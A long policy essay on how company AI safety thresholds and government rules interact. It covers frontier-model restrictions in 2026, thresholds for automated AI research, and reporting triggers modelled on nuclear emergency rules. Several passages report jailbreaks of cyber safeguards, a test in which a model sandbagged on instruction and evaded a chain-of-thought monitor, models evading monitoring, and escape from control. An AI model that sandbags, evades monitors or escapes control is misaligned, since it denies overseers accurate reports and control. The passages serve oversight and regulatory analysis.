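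OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce it publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that, as a result, OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

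The conditions are better than none, particularly the public announcement. The judgement about overall risk is the weak condition because "meaningfully" has no number attached. If developers took turns adjusting to each other, a 10% increase in total risk might look too small to matter each time, but five such increases would raise the total by 61%.

OpenAI measures its High threshold for biological weapons against the tools available in 2021, so competitors' newer models can't raise the baseline. But when its internal safety group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the risk from other companies' deployments, so that baseline can move. A regulator could adopt the fixed threshold without adopting the moving baseline for safeguards.

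Still, a government can't ignore marginal risk. If it restricts one model while equally capable ones stay on the market, attackers switch to those and defenders lose a tool. It also has little power over models from other countries. A government should use marginal risk to decide whether restricting one model would achieve anything, and absolute risk to set a standard that every developer must meet.

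### When the company was stricter

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its new model Claude Mythos Preview from the public, citing a leap in its hacking ability. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them.

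The federal government had no comparable threshold in April. On its first day in office, the Trump administration had rescinded a Biden-era requirement to submit safety tests (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*), and it had not yet replaced it. Anthropic gave up sales because of evidence that outsiders still considered partly unsettled. A law that barred companies from going further than a federal standard would not have addressed the model, so drafters should at least leave room for this kind of caution.

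### The executive order and the unpublished framework

The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June, directs federal agencies to build a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers of these models may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, whom they choose together with officials. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

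The 30 days come before release to partners, so a public release could be considerably later. The length seems to reflect bargaining rather than an estimate of how long testing takes. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, describes a rejected draft from May that allowed 90 days. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days. According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, the president withdrew an earlier version over concerns that it would make American AI less competitive.

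The agencies had 60 days to design the details. On 3 August, a White House official confirmed that the framework was finished but did not describe it (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified, and that the framework itself was unclassified but unpublished. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

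Two days later, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported, citing three unnamed people, that the policy would not cover open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. These models were less capable than the best American ones, so the exemption may do little harm at first. If open-weight models caught up, a fixed exemption would become a serious gap, because a developer cannot recall published weights.

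Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that by September a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the framework published. Open-source developers had largely missed the preview that the biggest companies received. The White House had still not released the framework by 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed basic questions that remained open, including which models it covers and whether developers may also share models with foreign governments.

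Because of this secrecy, outsiders cannot tell whether the state's threshold is stricter than the companies' or merely separate. The order's scope is clearer, but it fits AI research automation poorly. The benchmark tests only cyber capabilities, and the review happens before a release, so neither covers a model that a developer uses only for its own research.

### Restrictions at the government's request

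The administration acted before the framework existed. Anthropic had already released two stronger models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and relied on safeguards to limit misuse of Fable 5 for hacking. 9to5Mac, citing Axios, reported that officials had tried and failed to stop the release. On 12 June the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's staff, from using both models. Anthropic switched off the models for every customer to comply. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the directive the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

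The dispute was partly about marginal risk. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the government's letter gave no specific reason, but that it understood the concern to be a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration in which the technique exposed a few minor, already known software flaws, and found that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same without a jailbreak. It argued that recalling models over such findings would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone.

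Anthropic's argument about marginal risk is strong if it described the evidence correctly, because the government restricted one model and left others with the same ability on the market. But this is Anthropic's account of the government's case, and the government may have known more or may have worried that other jailbreaks would follow. Anthropic itself thought it likely that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of cyber capabilities.

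Customers regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the standoff as ending in a fragile truce. Anthropic added guardrails on cyber queries as part of the agreement, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Baran (2026) reported that the Commerce Department withdrew the restrictions after reassessing "diversion risk", which in export control means the risk that a product reaches users it should not. The department reserved the right to impose them again. Because diversion risk concerns who gets a product, not how much catastrophic harm is acceptable, the episode reveals little about the government's tolerance for such harm.

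On 26 June, OpenAI announced in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it was limiting its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) put the group at around 20 companies. Sol, the strongest model, was below OpenAI's own Critical threshold for cyber risk. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not assemble a complete working attack by itself.

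OpenAI also had its own reasons for a phased release, since it conceded that benchmarks can't capture every way people might use a model. But it objected to government clearance as a long-term default, because the process keeps good tools from defenders and other users. The government was therefore stricter than the company in this case, at least on who could have access and when.

Accounts differ on how much control officials had. OpenAI told Roytburg and Nolan that it shared customers' names with the government and received feedback, but they also report that customers needed government clearance. In *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, McNeal (2026) relays a report by The Information that chief executive Sam Altman described a much stronger role to staff, saying the government would be "approving access customer by customer".

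### Why critics call this licensing

The executive order says it does not create a licensing system, which would require companies to get official permission before selling a product, and OpenAI called its own cooperation voluntary. But OpenAI agreed to the limits two weeks after the government had forced Anthropic's best models offline. A company in that position can refuse in theory, but its managers will reasonably wonder how the government would respond.

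Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Fortune that the government was turning existing legal powers into "effectively a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, the former White House adviser who proposed private governance for AI, called the system "informal" licensing without consistent rules or firm limits on state power. Roytburg and Nolan also report that critics fear officials could favour some companies over others, because there are no published criteria and no appeal.

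For Anthropic, the description is close to literal, because the directive required a licence to export or transfer its models. For OpenAI, "de facto" seems fair for the preview period, but it is harder to judge whether the term fits the finished framework while its text is secret. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned in June that a voluntary scheme could become an expected standard once most companies took part. It added that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the classified threshold.

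That last point is the most damaging for an escalation ladder. Applicants for an ordinary licence at least know what they must do to get it. A developer that doesn't know where the state's threshold is can't build the safeguards before reaching it, and the main purpose of a threshold is to ensure that safeguards are ready in time.

### Rules for resolving a mismatch

A statute can settle in advance what happens when the company's threshold differs from the state's. The table applies four possible rules to the Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 cases.

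| Rule | Mythos Preview, where the company was stricter | GPT-5.6, where the state was stricter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The stricter threshold governs | Anthropic's restriction becomes a legal duty | The government's limits apply |
| State floor | Anthropic may restrict the model and later change its mind | The limits apply if the model crosses a published minimum standard |
| State override with reasons | Anthropic's decision stands | The limits apply once officials explain why OpenAI's threshold is too lenient |
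| Separate thresholds | Anthropic follows its own framework | OpenAI follows its own framework and answers the government separately |

Under a rule that the stricter threshold governs, it can be impossible to tell which threshold is stricter. Suppose the state allows at most a 1% chance per year of an incident with more than 50 deaths, and a company allows at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of one with more than 2,000. A model with a 2% chance of killing 100 people would break only the state's limit, while one with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 5,000 would break only the company's. The statute would therefore have to apply both limits in full. The rule also turns every cautious promise into a legal duty, which would discourage companies from making decisions like Anthropic's in April.

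A state floor avoids the second problem because a company can go beyond the minimum without binding itself. Developers can also plan for the floor if the government publishes it. The NSA has a good reason to keep its test questions secret, since developers could train models to do well or badly on them, and some questions might reveal real vulnerabilities. That reason does not apply to the risk tolerance behind the test, because officials could announce the severity of harm they are guarding against and the probability they will accept without disclosing any software flaws.

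Even without a finished standard, the company's threshold could apply by default, and officials could override it with a stricter one in a particular case if they explained why in writing, with a confidential annex where necessary. The Fable 5 directive was an override with no reasons given. If the Commerce Department had been required to explain what the jailbreak enabled that GPT-5.5 did not, Anthropic could have answered on the facts, perhaps within days. Anthropic supports a statutory power to block unsafe deployments if the process is transparent, fair and technically grounded, so such a rule might meet less resistance than the current arrangement. Giving reasons would be slower than issuing an unexplained order, but a statute could allow a short emergency restriction while officials write the explanation.

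The United States now has something close to separate thresholds. Their advantage is that the government's test is independent, so it is not affected if a company misjudges its own model or slants the result. But if separate thresholds are the only rule, the developer learns the government's view only at release. They work better as a second check that can lead the government to override the developer's assessment, with reasons.

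For AI research automation, a state floor would be the best of the four options if the government knew where to set it, but it currently has no threshold for this capability. It could start with overrides. A company would still reach the lower rungs of the ladder when it crossed its own threshold, but officials who wanted mandatory safeguards or limits on development sooner would have to give reasons. Each published decision would show developers more about how much risk the state will tolerate, and after several decisions the government would know enough to write a floor.

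## Matching the companies' AI research thresholds to government rungs

If a statute puts a developer on a rung when it "meets its AI research threshold", that phrase needs to mean roughly the same thing at every company, and at the moment it doesn't. Anthropic looks for a doubling in the pace of AI progress, OpenAI's highest level requires a fivefold speed-up, and Google DeepMind gives no number. All three also have tests based on what a model can do rather than on speed, and those differ too.

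### Anthropic's threshold

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, sets two tests for its AI research threshold, and meeting either is enough. The replacement test is met if Anthropic's models could do the work of all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The acceleration test is met if Anthropic observes or expects overall AI capabilities to improve at double the rate it would otherwise expect, and also double the fastest rate it has seen, without significant help from AI, over at least three model generations. Automation must also be a plausible cause of much of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

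Doubling the rate of progress squares the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each grow threefold in a normal year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9 times. Two such years of progress in one year give a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress, since researchers may still have to wait for computing power.

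In February, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Some readers thought this might refer to researchers' productivity, so in April Anthropic clarified that it meant progress in AI capabilities. The July revision addressed cases where AI only offsets a slowdown. If progress would have slowed to half its normal rate and AI tools bring it back to normal, AI has doubled the pace, but Anthropic does not count this as crossing the threshold because progress as a whole is not speeding up. Anthropic wants to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and it admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

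The safeguards are less definite than the threshold. Anthropic plans ambitious security projects, systematic tests of how its models behave, and central logs of all critical AI development, which AI systems would search for signs of trouble. It also plans to publish risk reports and have at least one outside party review them. Separately, it recommends that every developer at this level make a strong case that outsiders, employees and the models themselves are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require security at about level 4 on the five-level scale defined by the research institute RAND, which should withstand ordinary operations by the most capable state hackers.

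Anthropic does not promise to meet these recommendations if its competitors don't. It has dropped its first policy's pause commitment, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes. It does promise to delay development as needed in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it will wait until it has a strong case for safety or loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. A government that made Anthropic's promises compulsory would therefore impose useful monitoring duties, but no duty to delay if a close competitor was careless.

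### OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI tracks the same danger under the name AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", which OpenAI treats as an early indicator, or if it produces a generation's worth of improvement (such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3) in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps that up for several months. OpenAI gives about four weeks as an example of the faster pace, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace.

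For a model at High in self-improvement, OpenAI requires only security controls. For a model at High in cyber, it also requires safeguards against misuse and, before large-scale internal deployment, safeguards against misaligned behaviour. It is odd that the self-improvement category lacks the internal deployment requirement, because internal deployment is where a model would automate research.

At the Critical threshold, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI has never defined those safeguards or explained how a superhuman research scientist differs from today's narrowly superhuman systems. Both objections seem right. A court could enforce the halt but would struggle to decide when it should start or end.

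OpenAI's handling of cyber risk suggests what it might do about self-improvement. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that once OpenAI thought Astra might be Critical for cyber, it encrypted saved copies of the model and monitored all work in which the model used tools, with alerts sent to staff who can stop the work. OpenAI also required the model to pass alignment tests before internal use and paused any work that did not yet comply. A regulator could use these measures as a first draft of the missing standard for self-improvement, since they already cover internal deployment.

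The definitions may soon change. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework and that the company's new monitoring added about 20% computing overhead.

A drafter also has to choose the right OpenAI document. OpenAI (2026) published its compliance framework on 28 May, and that document has no separate category for self-improvement. OpenAI instead includes the subject in three tiers for loss of control:

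- A Tier 1 model can complete complex tasks but falls short of human experts, and it deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted tests.
- A Tier 2 model roughly matches an expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its chain of thought.
- A Tier 3 model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods, and is stealthy enough that monitoring cannot rule out an escape from human control.

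None of these tiers refers to the pace of research. A model that made research progress five times as fast without hiding anything would be Critical under the voluntary framework but might not even reach Tier 2 under the compliance framework. A statute that referred only to the compliance framework could miss the most important case.

### Google DeepMind's two levels

Google DeepMind also sets separate thresholds for accelerating AI research and automating it. In the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, a model reaches the acceleration level once the company has used it to speed up AI development and progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates". It reaches the automation level if it can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost.

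The company recommends security at about RAND's level 3 for acceleration and level 4 for automation. It also extended its safety case reviews, which examine a structured argument that the risks are acceptable, to large-scale internal deployments of models at these levels. In that respect it promises more than OpenAI does at High. But the word "substantially" lets the company decide how much acceleration is enough.

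### Which thresholds the companies have reached

Of the three companies, only Anthropic has declared that it met a threshold for dramatic acceleration or full replacement. Its 10 November filing was based partly on what the company expected from future models. That fits the acceleration test, which counts an expected doubling. A government that acted on the filing would be acting partly on a company's forecast.

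OpenAI made a smaller declaration a week later, on 17 November. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol below High. OpenAI calls Astra the first model at this level that it has deployed externally, which leaves open whether an internal model reached High earlier. For biological risk, the card has separate sets of evaluations for High and Critical, but for self-improvement it has a dedicated set only for High. This makes it harder for outsiders to judge how close the company is to Critical.

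The newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, credits OpenAI for admitting the High rating but doubts that its extra monitoring and alignment checks would be enough when they mattered most. OpenAI itself found that the new Astra evaded chain-of-thought monitoring better than its predecessor in some tests, so the model that helps most with research is also harder to supervise.

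Google reported in November 2025 that its model Gemini 3 Pro had reached neither research level. That assessment is now a year old, so it is a poor guide to whether Google's models have since reached either one.

| Level | What it measures | Latest assessment described here |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, automated research | Replacement of all research staff, or a doubled pace of progress | Declared met, November 2026 |
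| OpenAI, High | Help to each researcher, compared with 2024 | Reached by GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research scientist, or a fivefold pace | GPT-6.2 Astra rated below it, November 2026 |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | A substantially faster pace, with no figure | Gemini 3 Pro below it, November 2025 |
| Google DeepMind, automation | Replacement of any AI research team | Gemini 3 Pro below it, November 2025 |

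### Why the definitions do not convert cleanly

An official can't simply rank the companies' thresholds by how much AI speeds up research, because not all of them measure that. A company might replace its whole research staff with AI and go no faster, because it has no more computing power for experiments than before. It would meet Anthropic's replacement test but not its acceleration test. Another company might double its pace while people still choose every experiment, and it would meet only the acceleration test.

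Even the replacement tests differ on cost. A model that could do everyone's research work at three times the cost of human staff would meet Anthropic's test, which allows up to five times the cost. It probably would not meet Google DeepMind's, which requires roughly comparable cost. As computing gets cheaper, the same model could later cross Google DeepMind's threshold without becoming more capable.

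The speed tests also use different starting points. OpenAI compares current progress with 2024, while Anthropic uses the higher of two rates derived from its own history and expectations. If Anthropic's baseline were 1.6 times the 2024 pace, a company moving three times as fast as in 2024 would be moving at only 1.9 times that baseline and would narrowly miss a twofold threshold. An official who saw only "3×" and "2×" would wrongly conclude that the company had crossed it.

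OpenAI's High level is the hardest to convert because it describes giving every researcher a good assistant, without specifying a gain in speed or the replacement of researchers. Nobody has established how much faster a company moves with such assistants. The effect probably depends on whether the company is short of engineers or short of computing power.

From March 2025 until the February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic's policy had a closer counterpart to High, a lower threshold for fully automating entry-level research work. In version 3.4, Anthropic acknowledges that it may make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards. Until it adds them, the lower rungs have no Anthropic threshold to match.

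### A model that makes progress three times as fast

Suppose all three companies have the same model, and it makes AI progress three times as fast as a baseline they all agree on. The increase has lasted six months, automation is clearly the cause, and the pace still seems to be rising. This is the easiest case for converting the thresholds because it removes the differences in baseline. The table combines Anthropic's figure of ninefold growth in a normal year with the 20-week generation implied by OpenAI's example.

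| Pace of progress | Combined gain in one year | Time for one generation | Anthropic's twofold test | OpenAI's fivefold test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 9 times | 20 weeks | Not met | Not met |
| Twice as fast | 81 times | 10 weeks | Met | Not met |
| Three times as fast | 729 times | 6.7 weeks | Met | Not met |
| Five times as fast | 59,049 times | 4 weeks | Met | Met, if sustained |

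Anthropic would declare that it had met its threshold. That would put it on rung 3 of the illustrative four-rung ladder, where its promised safeguards become legal duties.

OpenAI would not have met the fivefold test. It could still be at Critical if it judged the model to be a superhuman research scientist, but it has not defined that term and could reasonably decide otherwise. The model would almost certainly be at High. If the statute treats Critical as OpenAI's threshold, the company stays on rung 1, or moves to rung 2 if it can't rule out Critical. If the statute treats High as the threshold, OpenAI moves to rung 3 like Anthropic, but only its promised security controls become compulsory.

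Google DeepMind would probably have to count a threefold increase as substantial, which would put it on rung 3 too, with its own security and safety case commitments. So three companies with the same model could have three different sets of duties, and two of them could be on different rungs.

A company could meet Anthropic's twofold test long before it meets OpenAI's. Suppose, for illustration, that the pace of progress doubles every six months. A company would then need about eight months to go from twice the normal pace to five times. If "several months" in OpenAI's test means three, the company would meet that test about 11 months after it met Anthropic's. In those 11 months, it would make about 3.7 years' worth of progress at the normal pace. OpenAI's early indicator is meant to prevent such a delay, so there is good reason to press the company to define it.

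### An agency conversion table

One solution is for an agency to maintain a public table that assigns each company's levels to rungs and gives reasons for each placement. For example, it could place Anthropic's threshold at rung 3 and OpenAI's High at rung 1. Companies would know in advance which rung each of their levels matched, and the agency could start without first inventing a measurement.

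The agency would need to revisit the table whenever a company changed its wording. Anthropic set a new test in February 2026 and revised it in April and July, so the agency would have had three versions to assess in less than five months. Each placement could be challenged, and officials would need internal data to defend it. At a minimum, the table should list the version of each framework it covers, and a company's old placement should stand until the agency has assessed the new text.

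A conversion table also can't supply a threshold that a company has not written. OpenAI has no level between High and Critical. In the threefold case, it may have passed High long before, and it has not reached Critical on speed. Duties may begin too early if the agency places High at rung 3, and they begin too late if it uses Critical. It would be better to require OpenAI to add a level in between, which would turn the table into a modest state minimum.

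### Letting one company's declaration move the others

Under a second approach, the first declaration by any company moves all of them. This removes the need to convert between the companies' definitions, and a company could no longer avoid duties by having the highest threshold. It also makes sense technically if the leading companies are close together, because a breakthrough at one suggests that the others may not be far behind.

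The cost is that one company's mistake affects everyone. Suppose that three companies have all really crossed a common danger line, and each has a 60% chance of declaring it within a year. If none has crossed the line, each has a 10% chance of declaring a crossing by mistake. If their decisions are independent, three ways of combining them give these results:

| Rule for moving all three companies | Chance of catching a real crossing | Chance of a false alarm |
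| --- | --- | --- |
| One company declares | 94% | 27% |
| Two companies declare | 65% | 3% |
| All three declare | 22% | 0.1% |

The figures are invented, and real decisions would not be independent. The companies watch each other and face the same commercial pressures, so one company's silence could encourage the others to stay silent. If they always made the same decision, all three rules would catch only 60% of real crossings. Still, the pattern is useful. Acting on one declaration is best when a false alarm would do little harm and a missed crossing would do a lot, while requiring two is better for burdensome restrictions.

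That suggests letting one declaration move every comparable developer to rung 2 but no further. Outside evaluators would then reach Anthropic's competitors before those companies had declared anything, and if Anthropic's filing was a false alarm for them, they would lose some time to the evaluations. The statute would need to define "comparable" so that a declaration by Anthropic doesn't affect a small company with much weaker models. Requiring two declarations would have had no effect in November, unless the statute counted OpenAI's High rating as equal to Anthropic's threshold.

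### A common indicator

A government could also make every company report the same measurement and set the rungs by it. For example, rung 2 might begin at 1.5 times a fixed baseline and rung 3 at twice the baseline. In the threefold case, all three companies would be on rung 3, regardless of their own frameworks.

A suitable measure is hard to find. One candidate is METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. It allows comparison across companies, but it measures what a model can do on test tasks, not how quickly a company is improving its models. Measuring the pace of progress would track the danger more closely, but officials would have to agree on a baseline, combine many capabilities into one figure, and decide how much of any increase came from automation and how much from buying more chips. Anthropic has struggled with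 this last problem even with full access to its own records.

Any measurement of pace also lags, because a company has to speed up before anyone can observe the increase. A common indicator would therefore work better as a backstop that can raise a company's rung than as a requirement for acting. If it were a requirement, a company that had openly declared its threshold met could ask to be moved back down because the official figure did not yet show the increase.

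### A separate rung for each company

The simplest choice is to accept the mismatch and put each company on a rung according to its own definition. A legislature could enact this immediately. This rule would have put Anthropic on rung 3 in November and left OpenAI on rung 1, or on rung 2 if OpenAI could not rule out Critical.

Putting the two companies on different rungs might be defensible if Anthropic's research were much more automated than OpenAI's, but the two declarations can't establish this. In the threefold case, the difference in rungs comes entirely from wording. Separate rungs are tolerable for reporting because the duties are light, but they are much harder to justify when they slow one company's research and not that of an equally fast competitor.

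The repairs work best together. Each company could reach rung 1 on its own definition, and one declaration could bring evaluators into all comparable companies. The agency could then use the evaluators' findings and its conversion table to decide which companies belong on rung 3. In the threefold case, OpenAI would be placed on rung 3 alongside Anthropic even though OpenAI had never declared itself Critical. The agency would still have to write most of OpenAI's safeguards, because OpenAI promises only security at High and its Critical safeguards do not yet exist.

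## Writing the reporting trigger and the government's response to it

An agency can place companies on rungs only if it learns that a threshold has been crossed in time to act. Suppose a legislature tries to guarantee that with one sentence: "A developer must notify the agency within 30 days after its chief executive determines that a model it has released meets the AI research threshold in its safety framework." The sentence specifies an event, a person who decides, a deadline and the models it covers, and nearly all of these choices are bad. It also leaves out what evidence the developer hands over and what the government does next.

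### The parts of a trigger clause

The reporting trigger in this draft is a finding that the model has met the threshold. This is the firmest event a drafter could pick, but it comes late, because a developer may need weeks of testing to be sure, and the model can stay in use meanwhile. Tests can also miss a crossing. OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor reading the model's chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of the answers the model got wrong on purpose. The result doesn't show that the model would do this without being told to, but it makes a finding of "not crossed" less reassuring. If developers start declaring crossings in the same week they release models, the legislature has picked too late an event.

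Officials hear earlier if the duty to report begins when the developer can no longer rule out that a model has crossed the threshold. However, a developer that tests very little will have little reason to doubt its models. The clause should therefore require a written finding for each new frontier model that the developer has ruled out a crossing, and a missing finding should count as a notice. The rule is just as likely to fail by producing too many notices. Anthropic conceded in February that ruling out its AI research threshold was becoming harder, and at some point no leading company will be able to do it for any new model. The agency would then receive the same notice for every new model and learn nothing from it.

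A trigger based on a forecast gives the longest warning. The EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks once a model meets a compute threshold, or once it becomes known that it will. Compute is easy to predict because companies plan it in advance. The month in which automation will double the pace of research is harder to predict. Anthropic's November filing counted progress the company expected, but another company could have looked at the same evidence and expected the doubling a year later. Forecasts are probably good enough for a rung 1 report, where a mistake does little harm. If a company's predicted date moves back three months every quarter, officials should stop relying on it.

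The draft also starts the reporting period when the chief executive decides. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the leadership decides, so the leadership could take a month to act on a recommendation without breaking the law. The reporting period should start when the staff who run the evaluations have the results. A named officer should still sign the notice, so that one person is accountable if it is late. Officials could detect delay by comparing the date of the results with the date of the notice, provided they can see both.

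A 30-day reporting deadline is too long, because OpenAI released Astra 27 days after it first warned the public about the model. It published that warning the day after reaching its conclusion, so a willing company can give a short notice within a day. The supporting evidence takes longer to assemble. Separate deadlines, perhaps one day for the notice and ten for the evidence, would give officials both a prompt warning and useful information.

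Officials who receive only a developer's conclusion have little way to check it. They also need the test results, an account of how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities, any internal dissent, and a list of the work that the developer has paused or continued. OpenAI already writes much of this down. The safeguards section of its Astra system card summarises an internal report that its Safety Advisory Group used, and an agency could ask for that report. The agency shouldn't ask for working attacks on unpatched software or a company's best research methods, because a government file of either would be a valuable target for theft.

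The word "released" is the most damaging one in the draft for AI research automation. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported in September that OpenAI had decided not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. The draft clause would never have applied to that model, however much work it did inside the company. Coverage has to begin during training and include internal deployment. It also has to include findings that aren't about any single model, because Anthropic's acceleration test measures the overall pace of progress. Gaps in coverage are hard to notice because officials won't expect a notice about a model they have never heard of. One warning sign would be a system card describing months of internal use that the agency didn't know about.

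The last part of the clause sets out what happens after the developer reports. A statute can put a duty on the developer, put a duty on the agency, or give the agency a power. A power leaves room for judgement, but an agency that has only a power can file the notice and do nothing. The statute could instead require the agency to answer within ten days of receiving the evidence, by accepting the developer's assessment, asking for more evidence, or moving the company to another rung. Anyone could then count the unanswered notices. The clause also needs a default for when the agency misses its deadline. For a model already in use inside the company, a sensible default might be that the developer can't expand that use until the agency replies.

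### How nuclear plants trigger a state response

The United States has had a trigger like this for nuclear power since 1980. The plant's operator reads its own instruments, and the readings can set off an evacuation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guide *Emergency Classification* defines four classes of emergency.

| Class | Condition of the plant | What the declaration sets in motion |
| --- | --- | --- |
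| Unusual event | Safety may be slipping, or there is a security threat | Staff get ready and take the first steps of a response |
| Alert | Safety has fallen substantially, or could | Emergency staff stand by, and outside authorities get current information |
| Site area emergency | Major failures of the functions that protect the public, or failures are likely | Response centres open, monitoring teams go out, and evacuation staff report for duty |
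| General emergency | Substantial core damage has happened or is close, or staff have lost physical control of the plant | Protective actions for the public, chosen in advance, begin |

An emergency action level is the reading or condition, such as a certain pressure inside the containment building, that puts the plant into one of these classes. Under the federal rule reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Appendix E to Part 50*, the operator agrees on the first set of levels with state and local authorities, and the NRC must approve them. The operator then reviews the levels with those authorities every year and needs the NRC's approval before replacing the whole scheme.

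Once the instruments show that the plant has exceeded an action level, the operator has 15 minutes to declare the emergency and another 15 to notify state and local authorities. Those authorities should then be able to alert people within about ten miles of the plant in roughly 15 minutes. A warning should therefore take at most about 45 minutes to get from the control room to the public.

The rule also forbids operators from treating the first 15 minutes as a grace period in which to repair the plant and avoid a declaration. AI law needs an equivalent, because a developer could otherwise rerun a test or patch a safeguard until the result looked better.

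The operator must notify the NRC immediately after the local authorities and within an hour of declaring an emergency, according to eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*. For an alert or anything more serious, it must also open a live data link to the NRC within that hour. During the event it must keep reporting, including on any plant behaviour it doesn't understand. Even outside an emergency, an operator that plans a news release about an event affecting public health or safety must notify the NRC within four hours of the event. A similar rule for AI would at least keep officials from learning about a threshold crossing from a company's blog.

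Fast notification would achieve little if the authorities then had to work out what to do. eCFR's *Emergency plans* requires state and local plans to rely on the operator's information for their minimum first response, so local officials don't wait for their own analysis. The NRC cannot issue a first operating licence unless it finds reasonable assurance that protective measures can and will be taken. It bases that finding partly on the Federal Emergency Management Agency's review of the state and local plans, and everyone involved must hold regular exercises. If local governments refuse to take part, a plant can still get its licence with the operator's own plan, and the NRC may presume that officials would generally follow it in a real emergency.

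No American nuclear plant has had a general emergency, the most serious class, since regulators set the criteria after the Three Mile Island accident, according to *Emergency Preparedness at Nuclear Plants* by NEI, the industry's trade body. Confidence in that class therefore comes mostly from exercises.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Research automation has no measure that gives the same result whether or not the person using it wants to declare an emergency. The closest thing in OpenAI's system card is a set of 41 real bugs from the company's own experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78.05%, or 32 of the 41, which was below the score OpenAI treats as a sign of its High level. But nobody has established what score corresponds to the very good assistant that the High level describes. OpenAI also describes its test results as a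 lower bound on what a model can do.

Readings could still be used to trigger a notice. A developer and an agency could agree in advance that a certain test score, or a certain share of research computing used by AI systems working alone, obliges the developer to send a "not ruled out" notice whatever its managers believe. People would then judge whether the model had crossed the threshold. As in the nuclear system, this would make delay hard to justify, but it would not treat a benchmark as a measure of the danger.

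The two kinds of emergency also move at different speeds. A radioactive release can reach people before a committee has time to deliberate. Research automation builds up over months, and a 15-minute deadline for declaring it would mostly produce bad declarations. But AI companies also face fast emergencies, such as a model breaking out of its test environment. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitors detect worrying activity. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff then have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is a false alarm, and otherwise they are expected to pause the work. This timing is close to the nuclear standard, and as in the nuclear case, the burden is on showing that there is no emergency. A statute should therefore set one deadline in days for a capability crossing and another in hours or less for a loss of control.

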